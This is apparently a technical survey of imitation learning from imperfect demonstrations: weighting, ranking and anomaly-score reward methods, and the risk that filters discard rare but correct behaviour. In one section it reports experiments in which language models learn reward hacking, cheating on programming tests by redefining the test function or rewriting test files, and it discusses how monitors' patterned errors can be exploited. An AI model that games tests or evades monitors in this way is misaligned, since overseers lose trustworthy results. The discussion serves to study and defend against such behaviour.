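Both methods do worse with the wrong score than with no scores at all, especially PN-GAIL, even though it gains the most from a correct score. If the score falls just below 0.09, PN-GAIL eliminates the mis-scored good action, while 2IWIL still leaves it at about 8%. This happens because PN-GAIL limits the reward. The limit stops a common fault from earning a high reward, but it also caps the good action's reward at 0.11, however rarely the learner takes it.

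The designer could remedy this by deliberately choosing unusual demonstrations for people to score. But both classifiers assume that the scored pairs are a random sample, so the designer would have to correct for the extra pairs, for example by giving them less weight when estimating η.

### Weights without human scores

Other methods compute the weights from the training process itself, and each has to assume something in place of the scores.

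Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations*, introduced WGAIL, which uses the two networks that GAIL already trains:

w(s,a) = [ (1/D(s,a) − 1) · π(a|s) ]^(1/(β+1))

Here β controls how far the weighted target may move from the demonstrators' average behaviour. The formula looks as if it depends on the learner, but in their derivation the best discriminator satisfies 1/D − 1 = w·π_demo/π, where π_demo(a|s) is how often the demonstrators take that action in that state. Substituting this makes the learner's probability π cancel, which leaves

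w(s,a) = π_demo(a|s)^(1/β)

In theory, the weight measures only how common an action is in its state. If 97 drivers stay in lane, 3 swerve and β is 1, the weights are 0.97 and 0.03, and the swerve's share of the weighted data falls from 3% to about 0.1%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that unlikely state-action pairs become even less likely. They justify the method by assuming that good demonstrations resemble one another while mistakes differ. Because actions are compared only within a state, swerving to avoid a child keeps its full weight if the log records when a child is in the road and every driver swerves in that state.

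When half of the demonstrations came from an optimal policy, a four-legged robot trained with WGAIL travelled 182 units, compared with 114 for plain GAIL and 130 for 2IWIL. When only one in eight demonstrations was optimal, both WGAIL and GAIL failed. Independent tests by Pan and colleagues were less favourable to WGAIL, which beat plain GAIL on three of four tasks when half the data was good and on two of four when a tenth was.

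SAIL, which Wang, Xu and Du introduced in *Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning via Adaptively-Selected Demonstrations* (2021), scores each demonstrated pair with the reward function that it is still learning. After a short warm-up, it keeps the pairs whose reward R is above a threshold K. The threshold starts at the median, so half of the pairs take part, and then falls towards the minimum. A graded version uses the weight

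w = 1/(1 + e^(K − R))

which is 0.73 for a pair one unit above the threshold and 0.27 for a pair one unit below it. The assumption is that a half-trained reward already rates good pairs above bad ones. With demonstrations from four imperfect policies, the graded version raised the return of a simulated two-legged runner from 462 to 4,035, but that of a swimming robot only from 52 to 54. By design, SAIL never admits a few of the lowest-rated pairs. A rare correct pair could easily be one of these, because it has little influence on the reward that rates it.

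UID (Wang, Du and Xu, *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, 2023) assumes that some demonstrations resemble the learner's current behaviour. Its discriminator subtracts a share α of the learner's distribution q from the demonstration distribution p and treats only the remainder, p − αq, as good. For example, if two state-action pairs each make up 10% of the demonstrations, and an untrained learner produces the first 12% of the time and the second 1%, then with α = 0.7 the subtraction leaves 1.6% for the first and 9.3% for the second. Early in training, this removes clumsy demonstrations and keeps skilled ones.

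An emergency swerve would keep its weight under this test if beginners rarely produce one. Creeping past a school might lose weight because it can look like a beginner's hesitation, while a driver who rolls smoothly through stop signs would keep full weight. The effect is also temporary. Wang, Du and Xu prove that at the end point of training the learner imitates the whole mixture, faults included, so the benefit comes from the path the learner takes to that point. In their tests, where a quarter of the data came from an optimal policy, UID achieved a return of 1,674 on a four-legged robot, compared with 1,179 for plain GAIL and 1,974 for IC-GAIL, which was also given human-style scores.

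A small set of trusted demonstrations can also replace the scores. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2024) presents ILMAR, which is a form of weighted cloning but addresses a problem that reward-learning methods share. A discriminator trained to recognise expert behaviour gives a low weight to anything the expert didn't do, including actions that would still improve the current policy. ILMAR trains a network to estimate which of two actions is better. It gives a demonstrated action weight only if the network estimates that the action is more likely than not to be better than the learner's own choice, so a mediocre demonstration can help early in training and lose its weight later.

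ILMAR's network learns from two rules, that expert actions rank above the learner's and that any demonstrated action ranks above a random one. ILMAR also checks whether each weighted update brings the policy closer to the expert data, and adjusts the network accordingly. Fan and colleagues gave it one trusted trajectory plus an unsorted set of 400 expert trajectories and 1,600 worse ones. On a scale where the expert scores 100, ILMAR averaged 93 over four simulated robots, against 77 for the best alternative and 71 for plain cloning. When the set contained only 100 worse trajectories, plain cloning already scored 98. If a demonstration includes a swerve that isn't in the trusted trajectory, the only direct training signal is that the swerve should rank above a random action, and the network has to generalise from that.

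### Learning from ranked trajectories

Giving a bad demonstration zero weight discards whatever it could have taught. T-REX, introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019), instead contrasts bad demonstrations with better ones. Someone ranks the trajectories from worst to best, and a network learns a reward for each step so that better trajectories have higher total rewards. The probability that trajectory j is better than trajectory i is calculated from the difference between their total rewards, with the same formula that TRAP uses in the driving tests described earlier.

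If two drives start with equal total rewards, a training update pushes up the reward for every step of the better drive and pushes down the reward for every step of the worse one. The pushes are equal in size, so they cancel for steps that both drives contain. If the only difference is that the worse driver ran a red light, the update lowers the reward only for running the light.

The learned reward can also favour behaviour better than any demonstration. Suppose three drives with three, two and one red lights are ranked from worst to best. A reward that falls with each red light would favour a drive with none, even though nobody demonstrated one. In simulation, policies trained with T-REX did significantly better than the demonstrations on both the runner and the one-legged hopper. But if the better drives were also faster, the network might learn to reward speed instead, so training requires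 enough ranked trajectories to separate the two explanations.

Ranking suits rare behaviour if the person ranking knows the context. If they rank a drive that swerves around a child above one that doesn't, that informs the reward directly, whether or not other drivers swerved. But if they rank the swerve last because they prefer smooth driving, the method will penalise swerving, which is worse than giving it no weight.

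D-REX, which Brown, Goo and Niekum introduced in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), needs no human rankings. It clones a policy from the demonstrations and ranks noisy rollouts of that policy, as TRAP does. Liu and colleagues point out that added noise need not make behaviour worse if some of the demonstrations are themselves random. The ranking also works against rare manoeuvres. In ordinary driving, most sharp swerves in the rollouts will come from the added noise, so the reward network learns that swerving is bad. It could learn that swerving can be right in an emergency only if the low-noise rollouts include emergencies that the cloned policy handles correctly.

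Later comparisons found that both methods performed poorly on mixed data. In the tests of UID, T-REX scored −556 and D-REX −1,751 on the four-legged robot, while plain GAIL scored 1,179. Wang, Xu and colleagues also got poor results from T-REX, but they had ranked the data only by which of two policies produced it. They suggest that this ranking was too coarse to infer a good reward. They attribute D-REX's poor results to the cloned policy, which learns from the same imperfect demonstrations.

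### Demonstrators of mixed skill

Pan and colleagues' method needs only a record of who gave each demonstration and a few expert checks, not scores or rankings. Suppose driver A acts well in 90% of her recorded pairs and driver B in 10% of his, and both contribute equally. A good pair then comes from A with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 90%, and a bad pair with probability 10%, so a classifier that only guesses the driver also helps tell good pairs from bad ones. If the drivers act well only 15% and 5% of the time, the probabilities are 75% and 47%, and the two kinds of pair are harder to tell apart. This is why the first stage of the method mislabelled many bad pairs as good when every demonstrator was poor.

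Nobody knows the drivers' percentages in advance, so the method starts with random guesses. It fits a score f(x), the probability that a pair x is good, then re-estimates each percentage as the share of that driver's pairs with f above 0.5, and repeats. If all the percentages come out nearly equal, the method counts the run as a failure and starts again. On the hardest data, this took up to about ten attempts.

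The learner's reward is −log(1 − f(x)), the same expression as PN-GAIL's upper limit. The reward is 2.30 for a pair with f = 0.9 and 0.11 for one with f = 0.1. Unlike GAIL's reward, this reward doesn't shrink when the learner repeats an action, so the learner could collect a high total by circling an easy stretch of road. Pan and colleagues prove that the method recovers the optimal behaviour only under a condition that rules out such looping.

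A second stage corrects the scores while the learner trains. It adds the learner's rollouts as bad examples, updates f, and selects the top-scoring share k of the demonstrations as good. Once that selection stops changing, the method freezes it, because by then the learner's rollouts are often good and treating them as bad would corrupt the scores. On the four-legged robot, with only 10% of the data good, the method's return was 5,932, compared with 3,316 without the repeated selection and 1,018 without the freeze.

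The choice of k had an equally large effect. With k at 5%, half the true share of good data, the return was still 5,888. It fell to 3,663 at 15% and 1,757 at 20%. Pan and colleagues conclude that including bad pairs does more harm than leaving out good ones, and recommend a small k. But all their good pairs came from a single well-trained policy, so the pairs left out were probably much like the ones selected. If a dataset's good behaviour includes a few rare manoeuvres, a small k could leave out every example of one of them.

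## Turning an anomaly score into a reward

The methods in the previous section infer a reward from the demonstrations and use weights to correct it. A designer can also skip that inference and use the anomaly score itself as the reward. The detector trains on the demonstrations and then scores every step of the learner's own rollouts, while a reinforcement learning algorithm searches for behaviour that the detector scores as normal. Detector errors matter more here than in screening, because a false alarm pushes the learner away from the behaviour every time it occurs instead of removing one example.

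### Rewarding familiar behaviour

Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Random Expert Distillation*, introduced an early method of this kind, known as RED. It uses the frozen-network score described earlier. If L(s,a) is the remaining disagreement between the two networks, the reward is

r(s,a) = exp(−σ₁ · L(s,a))

The designer picks σ₁ so that most demonstrated pairs get a reward of nearly 1. A pair with σ₁L = 0.05 gets 0.95, and one with σ₁L = 3 gets 0.05.

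RED's reward stays fixed throughout training, while GAIL's changes with its discriminator. In a simulated driving test with obstacles and a single human demonstration, RED's policies covered an average of 4,825 units of a 7,485-unit track before a collision, compared with 1,033 for cloned policies and 795 for GAIL. RED's policies were helped by starting from a cloned policy and by an extra penalty for ending an episode far from the demonstrations. Policies trained with an autoencoder in place of the two networks got nearly as far, averaging 4,378 units. On a simulated two-legged runner, RED scored lower than GAIL (3,072 against 4,516).

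In its ideal form, this reward is 1 for everything the expert might do and 0 for everything else. If 97 drivers stay in lane and 3 swerve, both actions are in the support and both earn 1, so a rare correct action is safe. A rare mistake is equally safe. Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*, give an example in which the demonstrator takes the wrong action in one state 10% of the time. RED assigns no cost to either action there, so a learner that takes the wrong one every time pays nothing for it. (A real network usually matches rare pairs less well than common ones, so in practice they would earn somewhat less than 1.)

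SQIL, a 2019 method that Brantley and colleagues describe, uses no anomaly score. It assigns the same positive reward to every recorded transition and zero to each of the learner's own transitions, so transitions from a faulty demonstration get the same reward as those from a good one.

DRIL, the method that Brantley and colleagues propose, measures familiarity by disagreement. It clones several policies, each from a different random resample of the demonstrations, and computes the variance of the probabilities that they give to an action:

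C(s,a) = average over i of (πᵢ(a|s) − π̄(a|s))²

Here π̄ is the average of the policies. If five policies give an action probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the variance is 0.1. If they all say about 0.95, it is nearly zero. DRIL then reduces this to two values:

cost(s,a) = −1 if C(s,a) ≤ q, and +1 otherwise

The threshold q is a high quantile of C over the demonstrations. Training alternates between lowering this cost in the learner's rollouts and behaviour cloning on the demonstrations. The cost does not account for how often the demonstrator took each action, so the cloning step keeps the learner close to those frequencies.

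Setting q at a quantile means that some demonstrated pairs always count as unfamiliar. At the 98th percentile, 2% of them receive a cost of +1. In the running example of 1,000 drives, that is 120,000 of the six million steps. The 20 emergency swerves take up only 600 steps, so all of them could be above the threshold, depending on how well the policies agree. A pair that occurs once is missing from about 37% of the resamples, which makes disagreement more likely, but if it has 30 near-copies, almost every resample contains some of them.

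On six Atari games, DRIL beat cloning in most comparisons, often by a lot, and it did about as well as cloning on most of the simulated control tasks. Brantley and colleagues generated the demonstrations with trained agents, so these tests show that a familiarity reward helps a learner recover from its own errors, but they provide little evidence about faults in the data.

### New to the learner, familiar from the demonstrations

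A learner can earn a familiarity reward by copying whatever is most common, and in a mixed dataset that may be the work of poor demonstrators. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Guided Policy Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, try to correct for this with a second detector. Their method, AGPO, assumes that the environment already provides a task reward R and adds a bonus to it:

total reward = R(s,a) + β · A_q(s′) · (1 − A_d(s,a))

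Both detectors output a number between 0 and 1. A_d trains on the demonstrations and is high for pairs unlike them. A_q trains on states the learner has visited and is high when the next state s′ is new. The bonus is therefore largest when a pair resembles the demonstrations and leads to a state the learner has not yet visited.

The second factor is based on the assumption, taken from research on exploration, that new states tend to be good ones. This is plausible when progress means reaching places that a beginner can't. Chen and colleagues found that the better trajectories in a simulated maze had higher anomaly scores.

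The product is less favourable to rare demonstrated behaviour. An action that few demonstrators showed and the learner has hardly tried, with A_d = 0.8 and A_q = 0.9, gets a bonus of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A common action that the learner has repeated many times, with A_d = 0.1 and A_q = 0.2, gets the same bonus, 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The rare action's novelty only offsets its rarity until the learner has practised it. When A_q has fallen to 0.2, the bonus is 0.04. A common fault that is new to the learner, with A_d = 0.1 and A_q = 0.9, gets 0.81.

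In the main experiments, four policies of very different skill supplied the demonstrations. On the runner, for example, their returns were 5,472, 2,018, 1,513 and 1,040, and each supplied a quarter of the data. AGPO came close to the best demonstrator on several tasks and exceeded it on two. An earlier method that gave a bonus for resembling the demonstrations as a whole often did worse than reinforcement learning without any demonstrations. The task reward probably contributed to AGPO's results, because it can outweigh a misleading bonus, and most imitation learning problems don't have a task reward.

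### Carrying an anomaly penalty back in time

An anomaly score describes the present state, but the action that caused a problem may have come much earlier. When a robot hand loosens its grip slightly, it may still be in a familiar state, and the score jumps only when the object falls. *GUARD* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by feeding the score into a value function, which estimates the total reward that will follow each action.

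GUARD starts from a cloned policy and never changes its parameters. The detector U is the flow score of Xu and colleagues, fitted to the demonstrations that trained the policy. The reward for a step that leads to state s′ is

r_U = −(log U(s′) − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of log U over a batch of the policy's own rollouts. If μ is 2 and σ is 0.5, a next state with a log score of 3 earns −2, and one with a log score of 1.5 earns +1. The logarithm keeps a few enormous scores from dominating.

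In the simulated tasks, the task reward is 0 when the robot is in a successful state and −1 otherwise. GUARD standardises this in the same way and adds the two rewards with equal weight. It then trains a function Q(s,a) towards the target

r + γ · Q(s′,a′)

where r is the combined reward and a′ is the next action. Each update passes information back by one step, so the penalty for dropping the object gradually reaches the actions that led to it. The loosened grip therefore gets a low value before anything looks wrong.

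The policy turns random noise into an action in ten steps. At each step, GUARD adjusts the unfinished action in the direction that raises Q. To avoid exploiting errors in the Q estimate, it trains five Q functions and uses their average minus half their standard deviation. It first trains them on 800 rollouts of the original policy. Because the adjusted policy visits different states, it then trains them on 150 more rounds of 24 rollouts each, with the adjustments applied.

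Gupta and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks for a robot hand: moving a ball, turning a pen, hammering a nail and opening a door. In the perturbed version they added random noise to the actions. The average success rates were:

| Steering signal | Normal dynamics | Perturbed dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| None (cloned policy) | 60% | 41% |
| Value function, task reward only | 66% | 50% |
| Current anomaly score, no value function | 72% | 52% |
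| Predicted future states (DynaGuide) | 75% | 60% |
| GUARD | 96.0% | 80.0% |

The anomaly reward and the value function both seem to matter. Removing the anomaly reward lowers performance by 30 points under either condition, and removing the value function lowers it by 24 and 28. The second comparison is less clean because the version without a value function trained only on the demonstrations, without rollouts. GUARD also didn't do best in every test. On the pen task with noise, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 62% for the task reward alone.

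On the door task, replacing the detector with any of three others lowered the success rate only slightly, from 95% to 89–91%. A fourth alternative, a score based on how badly a model predicted the next state, lowered it to 61%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this score can be high because the model is poor rather than because the state is unusual.

They also trained GUARD in simulation and moved it to a real robot hand holding a screwdriver, with 20 trials per method. Success at rotating the screwdriver rose from 20% to 60%. Success at reorienting it rose from 70% to 95% with the palm down but fell from 30% to 10% with the palm up. On the real hand, the screwdriver often turned mid-movement, which had rarely happened in simulation, so the value function had been trained on very few examples of it.

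GUARD can preserve rare but correct behaviour if the behaviour adds more task reward than it loses in familiarity reward. Suppose that half the steps in the first batch of rollouts were successful, so that after standardisation a successful step has a task reward of +1 and any other step has −1. A recovery that spends ten steps in states two standard deviations less familiar than usual loses 20 in familiarity reward. Ignoring discounting, it increases the total reward if it produces more than ten extra successful steps, because each one raises the task reward by 2. If familiarity were the only reward, success at the task would not offset the loss.

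### Labelling recordings that have no rewards

The methods above score new rollouts, but a designer may have only a large set of old recordings of mixed quality and no safe way to collect more. Qu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings*, label such recordings by how closely they resemble a trusted example, which can be a single expert episode with no recorded actions.

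Their method, TGE, trains a diffusion model on short segments of the unsorted recordings and uses part of it to compress each segment into a vector z. Segments with similar movement over time get similar vectors. If d̄ is the average distance from z to its m nearest neighbours among the expert's vectors, the label is

r(z) = −log(1 + d̄)

(The paper omits the minus sign from this formula, but the stated aim of maximising r while staying close to the expert requires one.) A standard offline reinforcement learning algorithm then trains on the labelled recordings.

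The logarithm keeps the labels of bad and worse segments distinct, even far from the expert. At distances of 1, 10 and 100 the labels are −0.69, −2.40 and −4.62, whereas a reward of exp(−d̄) would be practically zero at both 10 and 100. Qu and colleagues report that TGE matched or beat earlier methods on a range of simulated movement and manipulation tasks, with the clearest advantage when the recordings contained little expert-like behaviour.

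TGE compares each segment with the expert episode, so it doesn't directly penalise a segment for being rare in the recordings. This helps a rare manoeuvre only if the expert episode contains something like it. If the expert episode were a ten-minute drive with no emergency, TGE would give every swerve in the recordings a low label, which would also lower the return of the steps before the swerve.

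### When ending the episode pays

TGE's labels are never above zero. This can completely change which behaviour is best when the learner has some control over how long an episode lasts, because the sign of the rewards then matters as well as the differences between them.

Suppose a car is in unfamiliar roadworks with 20 steps left, and each step has a reward of −0.5. Driving on carefully gives a total of −10. If a collision ends the episode and no rewards follow, colliding at once avoids most of that negative reward. A reward meant to keep the car close to good driving then favours crashing, unless there is a large enough bonus for finishing the drive or penalty for crashing.

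*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) traces this to an implicit assumption in many imitation methods that everything after the end of an episode earns zero reward. This makes ending an episode attractive if ordinary steps earn negative rewards, and unattractive if they earn positive ones. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the first case termination bias, and reports that a version of GAIL with always-negative rewards failed to learn when episodes could end in several ways.

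Always-positive rewards, like those of RED and ordinary GAIL, have the opposite problem. Kostrikov and colleagues describe a task with two states and a goal, in which the expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. A learner could instead step back once from the second state to the first and start again. With natural logarithms, the rewards in their example are 0.69 for the first move, 1.10 for the move to the goal and about 0 for the step back. At γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward is 1.78 for the expert's route and 2.44 for the detour, because the learner collects the first reward twice.

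Either bias can also make a method look better than it is. In a task where surviving longer is always good, a positive reward will help the learner even if the detector has learned nothing.

The remedy that Kostrikov and colleagues propose is to treat the end of the episode as a state and learn a reward for it, as for any other. If r_end is that reward and the episode ends at step T, the last step counts as

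r(s_T, a_T) + γ · r_end / (1 − γ)

as though the learner stayed in the end state forever. With γ = 0.99, an r_end of −0.5 adds −49.5 to the last step, which removes the incentive to crash. But one reward for every kind of ending doesn't distinguish a collision from a safe arrival. The 2020 paper on neutral rewards makes this objection, and notes that a learner may then match how often the expert's episodes end without completing the task. RED's extra penalty for ending an episode in unfamiliar territory is a cruder fix, but it can make that distinction. Fixed-length episodes avoid the problem altogether, and the simulated episodes in the GUARD tests all lasted 200 steps.

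### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

One kind of added reward can't distort the learner's goal. Ng, Harada and Russell described it in 1999. The designer assigns every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to each step from s to s′ the amount

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode, the discounted sum of these additions is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

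The potentials of all states between the first and last cancel when the additions are totaled over an episode. If the potential of every end state is zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy from a given starting state. The additions therefore don't change which policy is best. They can still speed up learning, because the learner gets feedback at every step instead of waiting for the outcome.

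An anomaly penalty generally isn't potential-based. Suppose each step in an unfamiliar state reduces the reward by 2. A 30-step emergency swerve then loses 60, which nothing later in the drive restores, so swerving is the best choice only if it avoids a loss greater than 60. If the designer instead gives unfamiliar states a potential of −2 and familiar ones a potential of 0, entering the swerve subtracts 2 and leaving it adds 2 back (with γ close to 1), so the total reward barely changes.

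The cancellation that removes the penalty for the swerve also removes it for faults, such as when a driver drifts over the centre line and returns. Potential-based additions therefore can't make the learner avoid unfamiliar behaviour that the task reward permits. RED has no task reward, so with a potential-based reward every behaviour from the same starting point would earn the same total, and the learner would have nothing to optimise.

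The choice therefore depends on whether the designer has a trustworthy task reward. If so, and the demonstrations only need to help the learner find it, it makes sense to build a potential from the demonstrations, as do two earlier methods that Chen and colleagues mention. AGPO and GUARD instead use plain additions to the reward, which may change the best policy. This distortion should shrink during AGPO's training as states stop being new, but it remains in GUARD.

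### Penalising a flagged rollout or excluding it

With a yes-or-no detector, a designer can lower the reward of a flagged trajectory or leave it out of the update. The most direct comparisons of these two options come from experiments on language models that learn to cheat on programming tests, a behavior called reward hacking. The flagged trajectories in these experiments are the learner's own rollouts, which, unlike recorded demonstrations, change as the learner responds to the penalty.

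Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems. An answer receives a reward of 0.5 if the code compiles and another 3 if it passes the tests. An answer can exploit a loophole by redefining the function that runs the tests so that everything passes. The model learned to do this in every run on the standard problems without a monitor.

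For each problem, the model writes 16 answers. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average of the 16 and less likely if it is below. Suppose that 4 answers are correct, 8 are wrong and 4 cheat, and that the monitor catches 3 of the 4 cheats:

- With a penalty of 3, the caught cheats earn 0.5 and the average is 1.44. The missed cheat is 2.06 above the average, but the three caught ones are each 0.94 below it, so on balance the update discourages cheating.
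- With exclusion, the average of the remaining 13 answers is 1.65. The missed cheat is 1.85 above it and nothing offsets this, so the update encourages cheating.

A penalty can thus work despite some missed cheats, but only if it is large enough. If the 4 correct answers had been wrong too, a caught cheat would earn the same as an honest failure, and the missed cheat would outweigh the caught ones. Doubling the penalty to 6 would make the caught cheats outweigh the missed one.

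False alarms are a reason to exclude flagged answers rather than penalise them. If the monitor flags a correct answer, excluding it wastes the answer, while a penalty of 3 drops its reward below the average and teaches the model to avoid a correct solution.

The first experiments with this loophole, run in 2025 with three training runs per condition, are consistent with the arithmetic. A perfect monitor almost eliminated cheating, reducing it from 79% without a monitor to about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with exclusion. With a language-model judge that was right only about half the time during training, two of the three exclusion runs ended in cheating, while penalties still gave some protection. At the same monitor accuracy, exclusion did 2.3 percentage points less damage to honest programming than penalties did. Exclusion also failed in a way that penalties don't, because in one run the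 monitor excluded more than half of the answers and the cheats it missed dominated the rest.

The 2026 experiments, which used ten runs for each condition and trained for twice as long, were less favourable to penalties. Wong and colleagues tried penalties based on a language-model judge and on a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. With a standard penalty from either, most runs still ended in cheating, whereas in 2025 a probe with a penalty had prevented it in all three runs. The probe's training data probably explain much of the difference, because the 2025 probe had learned from examples of this loophole and the standard 2026 probe had not. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on cheating answers from the same environment, penalties suppressed cheating again.

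A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it worked. Wong and colleagues simulated imperfect monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real ones of equal or higher accuracy. The learner cannot exploit random errors. With 90% accuracy, cheating gets an average reward of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8, while an honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time gets 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

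On a problem that the model never solves, though, an honest attempt earns only 0.2 and cheating still earns more. This may be one reason why, without a monitor, 60% of runs on an easier set of problems ended in cheating, compared with 100% on the standard set.

A real monitor's errors follow patterns that the learner can come to exploit. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend excluding the answers that a probe flags instead of penalising them, because exclusion reveals less about what the probe detects. They found no such benefit for judges. Stronger penalties suppressed cheating better, but when the penalty was proportional to the monitor's score and had double weight, 40% of runs collapsed into producing almost only wrong answers.

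Two further tests don't settle whether exclusion or a penalty works better. In one, a model answered medical questions in which the patient suggested a diagnosis, and it learned to agree with wrong suggestions. A probe with a penalty didn't help. Exclusion, combined with a lower threshold and easier questions, reduced the agreement by 22.4 points and lowered performance by 1.2 points. In the other test, the model wrote biographies and learned to invent facts. The same combination reduced this by only 9 points, and exclusion itself seemed slightly worse than a penalty would have been.

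*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) compares two intermediate options, subtracting a fixed amount from a suspected cheat's training signal and scaling the signal down. Scaling worked better. It reduces the signal most for cheats that earned a high reward, which do the most harm, and barely changes it for rollouts that earned almost nothing, while subtraction lowers both by the same amount.

### Removing faulty demonstrations or penalising what they teach

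The experiments so far began with a model that hardly ever cheated. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) started one stage earlier, with faulty demonstrations. A stronger model wrote solutions to number puzzles, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. About 1.2% of those, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating, for example by rewriting the test file.

Cloning these demonstrations left the cheating rate near zero, as expected from the arithmetic at the start of the report. But the next stage was reinforcement learning with the flawed tests as the reward, which can amplify a cheat that appears in only 1% of rollouts. Qwen2.5-7B, which had not learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, cheated on over 96% of the puzzles after both stages. Llama 3.1 8B, which is of similar size, hardly cheated at all after the same training.

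Khalifa and colleagues then compared two remedies on Qwen2.5-7B. The first was to remove the cheating demonstrations before cloning, which kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The model solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any condition. The second was to keep the demonstrations and penalise cheating in the model's later rollouts, with penalties of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. All three penalties brought cheating below 20%, and larger ones worked better. Honest performance continued to improve.

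This is not a like-for-like comparison of exclusion and penalties, because the filter kept the habit from forming, while the penalty had to undo a habit that had already formed. The penalties were also mild. A cheat earned 1 before the penalty and an honest failure earned 0, so even with a penalty of 0.75, cheating on an unsolvable puzzle earned 0.25.

Filtering requires a reliable check of whether each demonstration really solved its puzzle, but the check runs only once, on a fixed set. The penalty requires a detector that runs throughout training, though in this environment it only has to check whether a file has changed. Khalifa and colleagues recommend filtering where a one-off check is feasible and penalties otherwise. Their check was exact because a computer can verify a sum. A filter based on an anomaly score might have missed the cheats, or removed unusual honest solutions along with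 them.

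## When correct but rare behaviour is discarded

A filter can do well on the usual measures of accuracy and still remove every example of one kind of correct behaviour. Suppose a detector flags 50 of the 1,000 drives in the running example, including all 20 with a correct emergency swerve:

| Kind of drive | Total | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 30 | 27 | 90% |
| Ordinary | 950 | 3 | 0.3% |
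| Emergency swerve | 20 | 20 | 100% |

The detector catches 90% of faulty drives and classifies 97.4% of all drives correctly. It wrongly flags 23 of the 970 legitimate drives, a false alarm rate of 2.4%, well under a 5% limit. But those 23 include every emergency swerve, so deleting the flagged drives would leave the dataset with no examples of that behaviour.

### What an average false alarm rate hides

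The overall false alarm rate is the average of the rates for each group of legitimate drives, weighted by group size. Swerves make up 2.1% of the legitimate drives, so flagging all of them adds only 2.1 points. If a group's share is g, a limit of α on the overall rate allows the detector to flag up to a fraction α/g of that group. With α at 5% and g at 2.1%, this fraction is above 1, so the detector could flag every swerve and stay within the limit. The designer would have to lower α to about 1% to be sure of keeping half of them.

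The conformal rule bounds the same average. Its guarantee applies to a drive picked at random from all the legitimate ones, not to one already known to contain a swerve. With 50 calibration drives and a 5% limit, the threshold is the 49th smallest score. If swerves score higher than everything else, the threshold reaches their level only when at least two of the 50 calibration drives contain one, which happens about 28% of the time. If exactly two do, a new drive with a swerve would still exceed the threshold two times in three.

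The gap between groups can be large. In *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) used conformal calibration to list possible species for each plant photograph, with a threshold that should put the right species on the list 90% of the time. The lists averaged 1.57 species, but for 421 of the 1,081 species, the list included the right answer less than half the time. (Most species had fewer than ten test photos, so the individual rates are rough.) *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) describes the same tendency in other work on data with many rare classes.

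Anomaly detectors can also treat groups unequally. In *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) simulated two equal groups of people with the same share of true outliers, then changed one group, for example by shrinking it or making its measurements noisier. They tested LOF, isolation forest, an autoencoder and a detector designed to be fair. All four became unfair under some of these changes, but the changes that caused unfairness differed between detectors. The researchers point out that groups can differ in density or variance for natural reasons, so better recording would not always fix the problem.

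### When no other demonstration shows the response

Deleting three ordinary drives does almost no harm, because 947 others show much the same thing. But without the 20 swerves, the policy has no example of what to do when a child runs into the road. It has to extrapolate from other situations, and in nearly all of those the right action was to stay in lane.

An ordinary test may not reveal the damage. Suppose the policy handles 90% of emergencies when trained with the swerves and none when trained without them. Emergencies occur in 2% of drives, so discarding the swerves lowers its average success rate by 1.8 points, say from 95% to 93.2%, and each extra failure could kill someone. Detecting that drop reliably would take well over a thousand test drives with each policy.

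Unusual demonstrations can also show how bad a mistake would be. Competent drivers almost never hit anyone, so a learner has to infer how bad a collision is from how drivers avoid it. Inverse reinforcement learning struggles with this because people avoid both catastrophes and minor nuisances. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, use the care that people take as extra evidence. They test this on a grid of 24 squares with a cliff along one side. At each move the player chooses a direction and a level of care c, and the move goes as intended with probability 1 − 2^(−c). Each extra level of care carries the same penalty.

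For example, suppose each level reduces the player's reward by 1 and any slip sends the player over the cliff, for a loss of L. Raising the level from c − 1 to c lowers the chance of a slip by 2^(−c), which is worthwhile if L is above 2^c. A player who chooses level 5 therefore judges the loss to be between 32 and 64, while one who chooses level 10 judges it to be between 1,024 and 2,048. If the log recorded only directions, the two players could look identical.

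One of the researchers played ten games, from which the method learned that falling off the cliff was extremely bad, although the inferred rewards varied a lot. A standard method without the care setting greatly underestimated the penalty, even with 10,000 computer-generated rollouts. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the standard method also ran in a version of the grid where moves never slipped. Players showed how careful they were being by holding down a key, but a real system would have to infer this, perhaps from speed.

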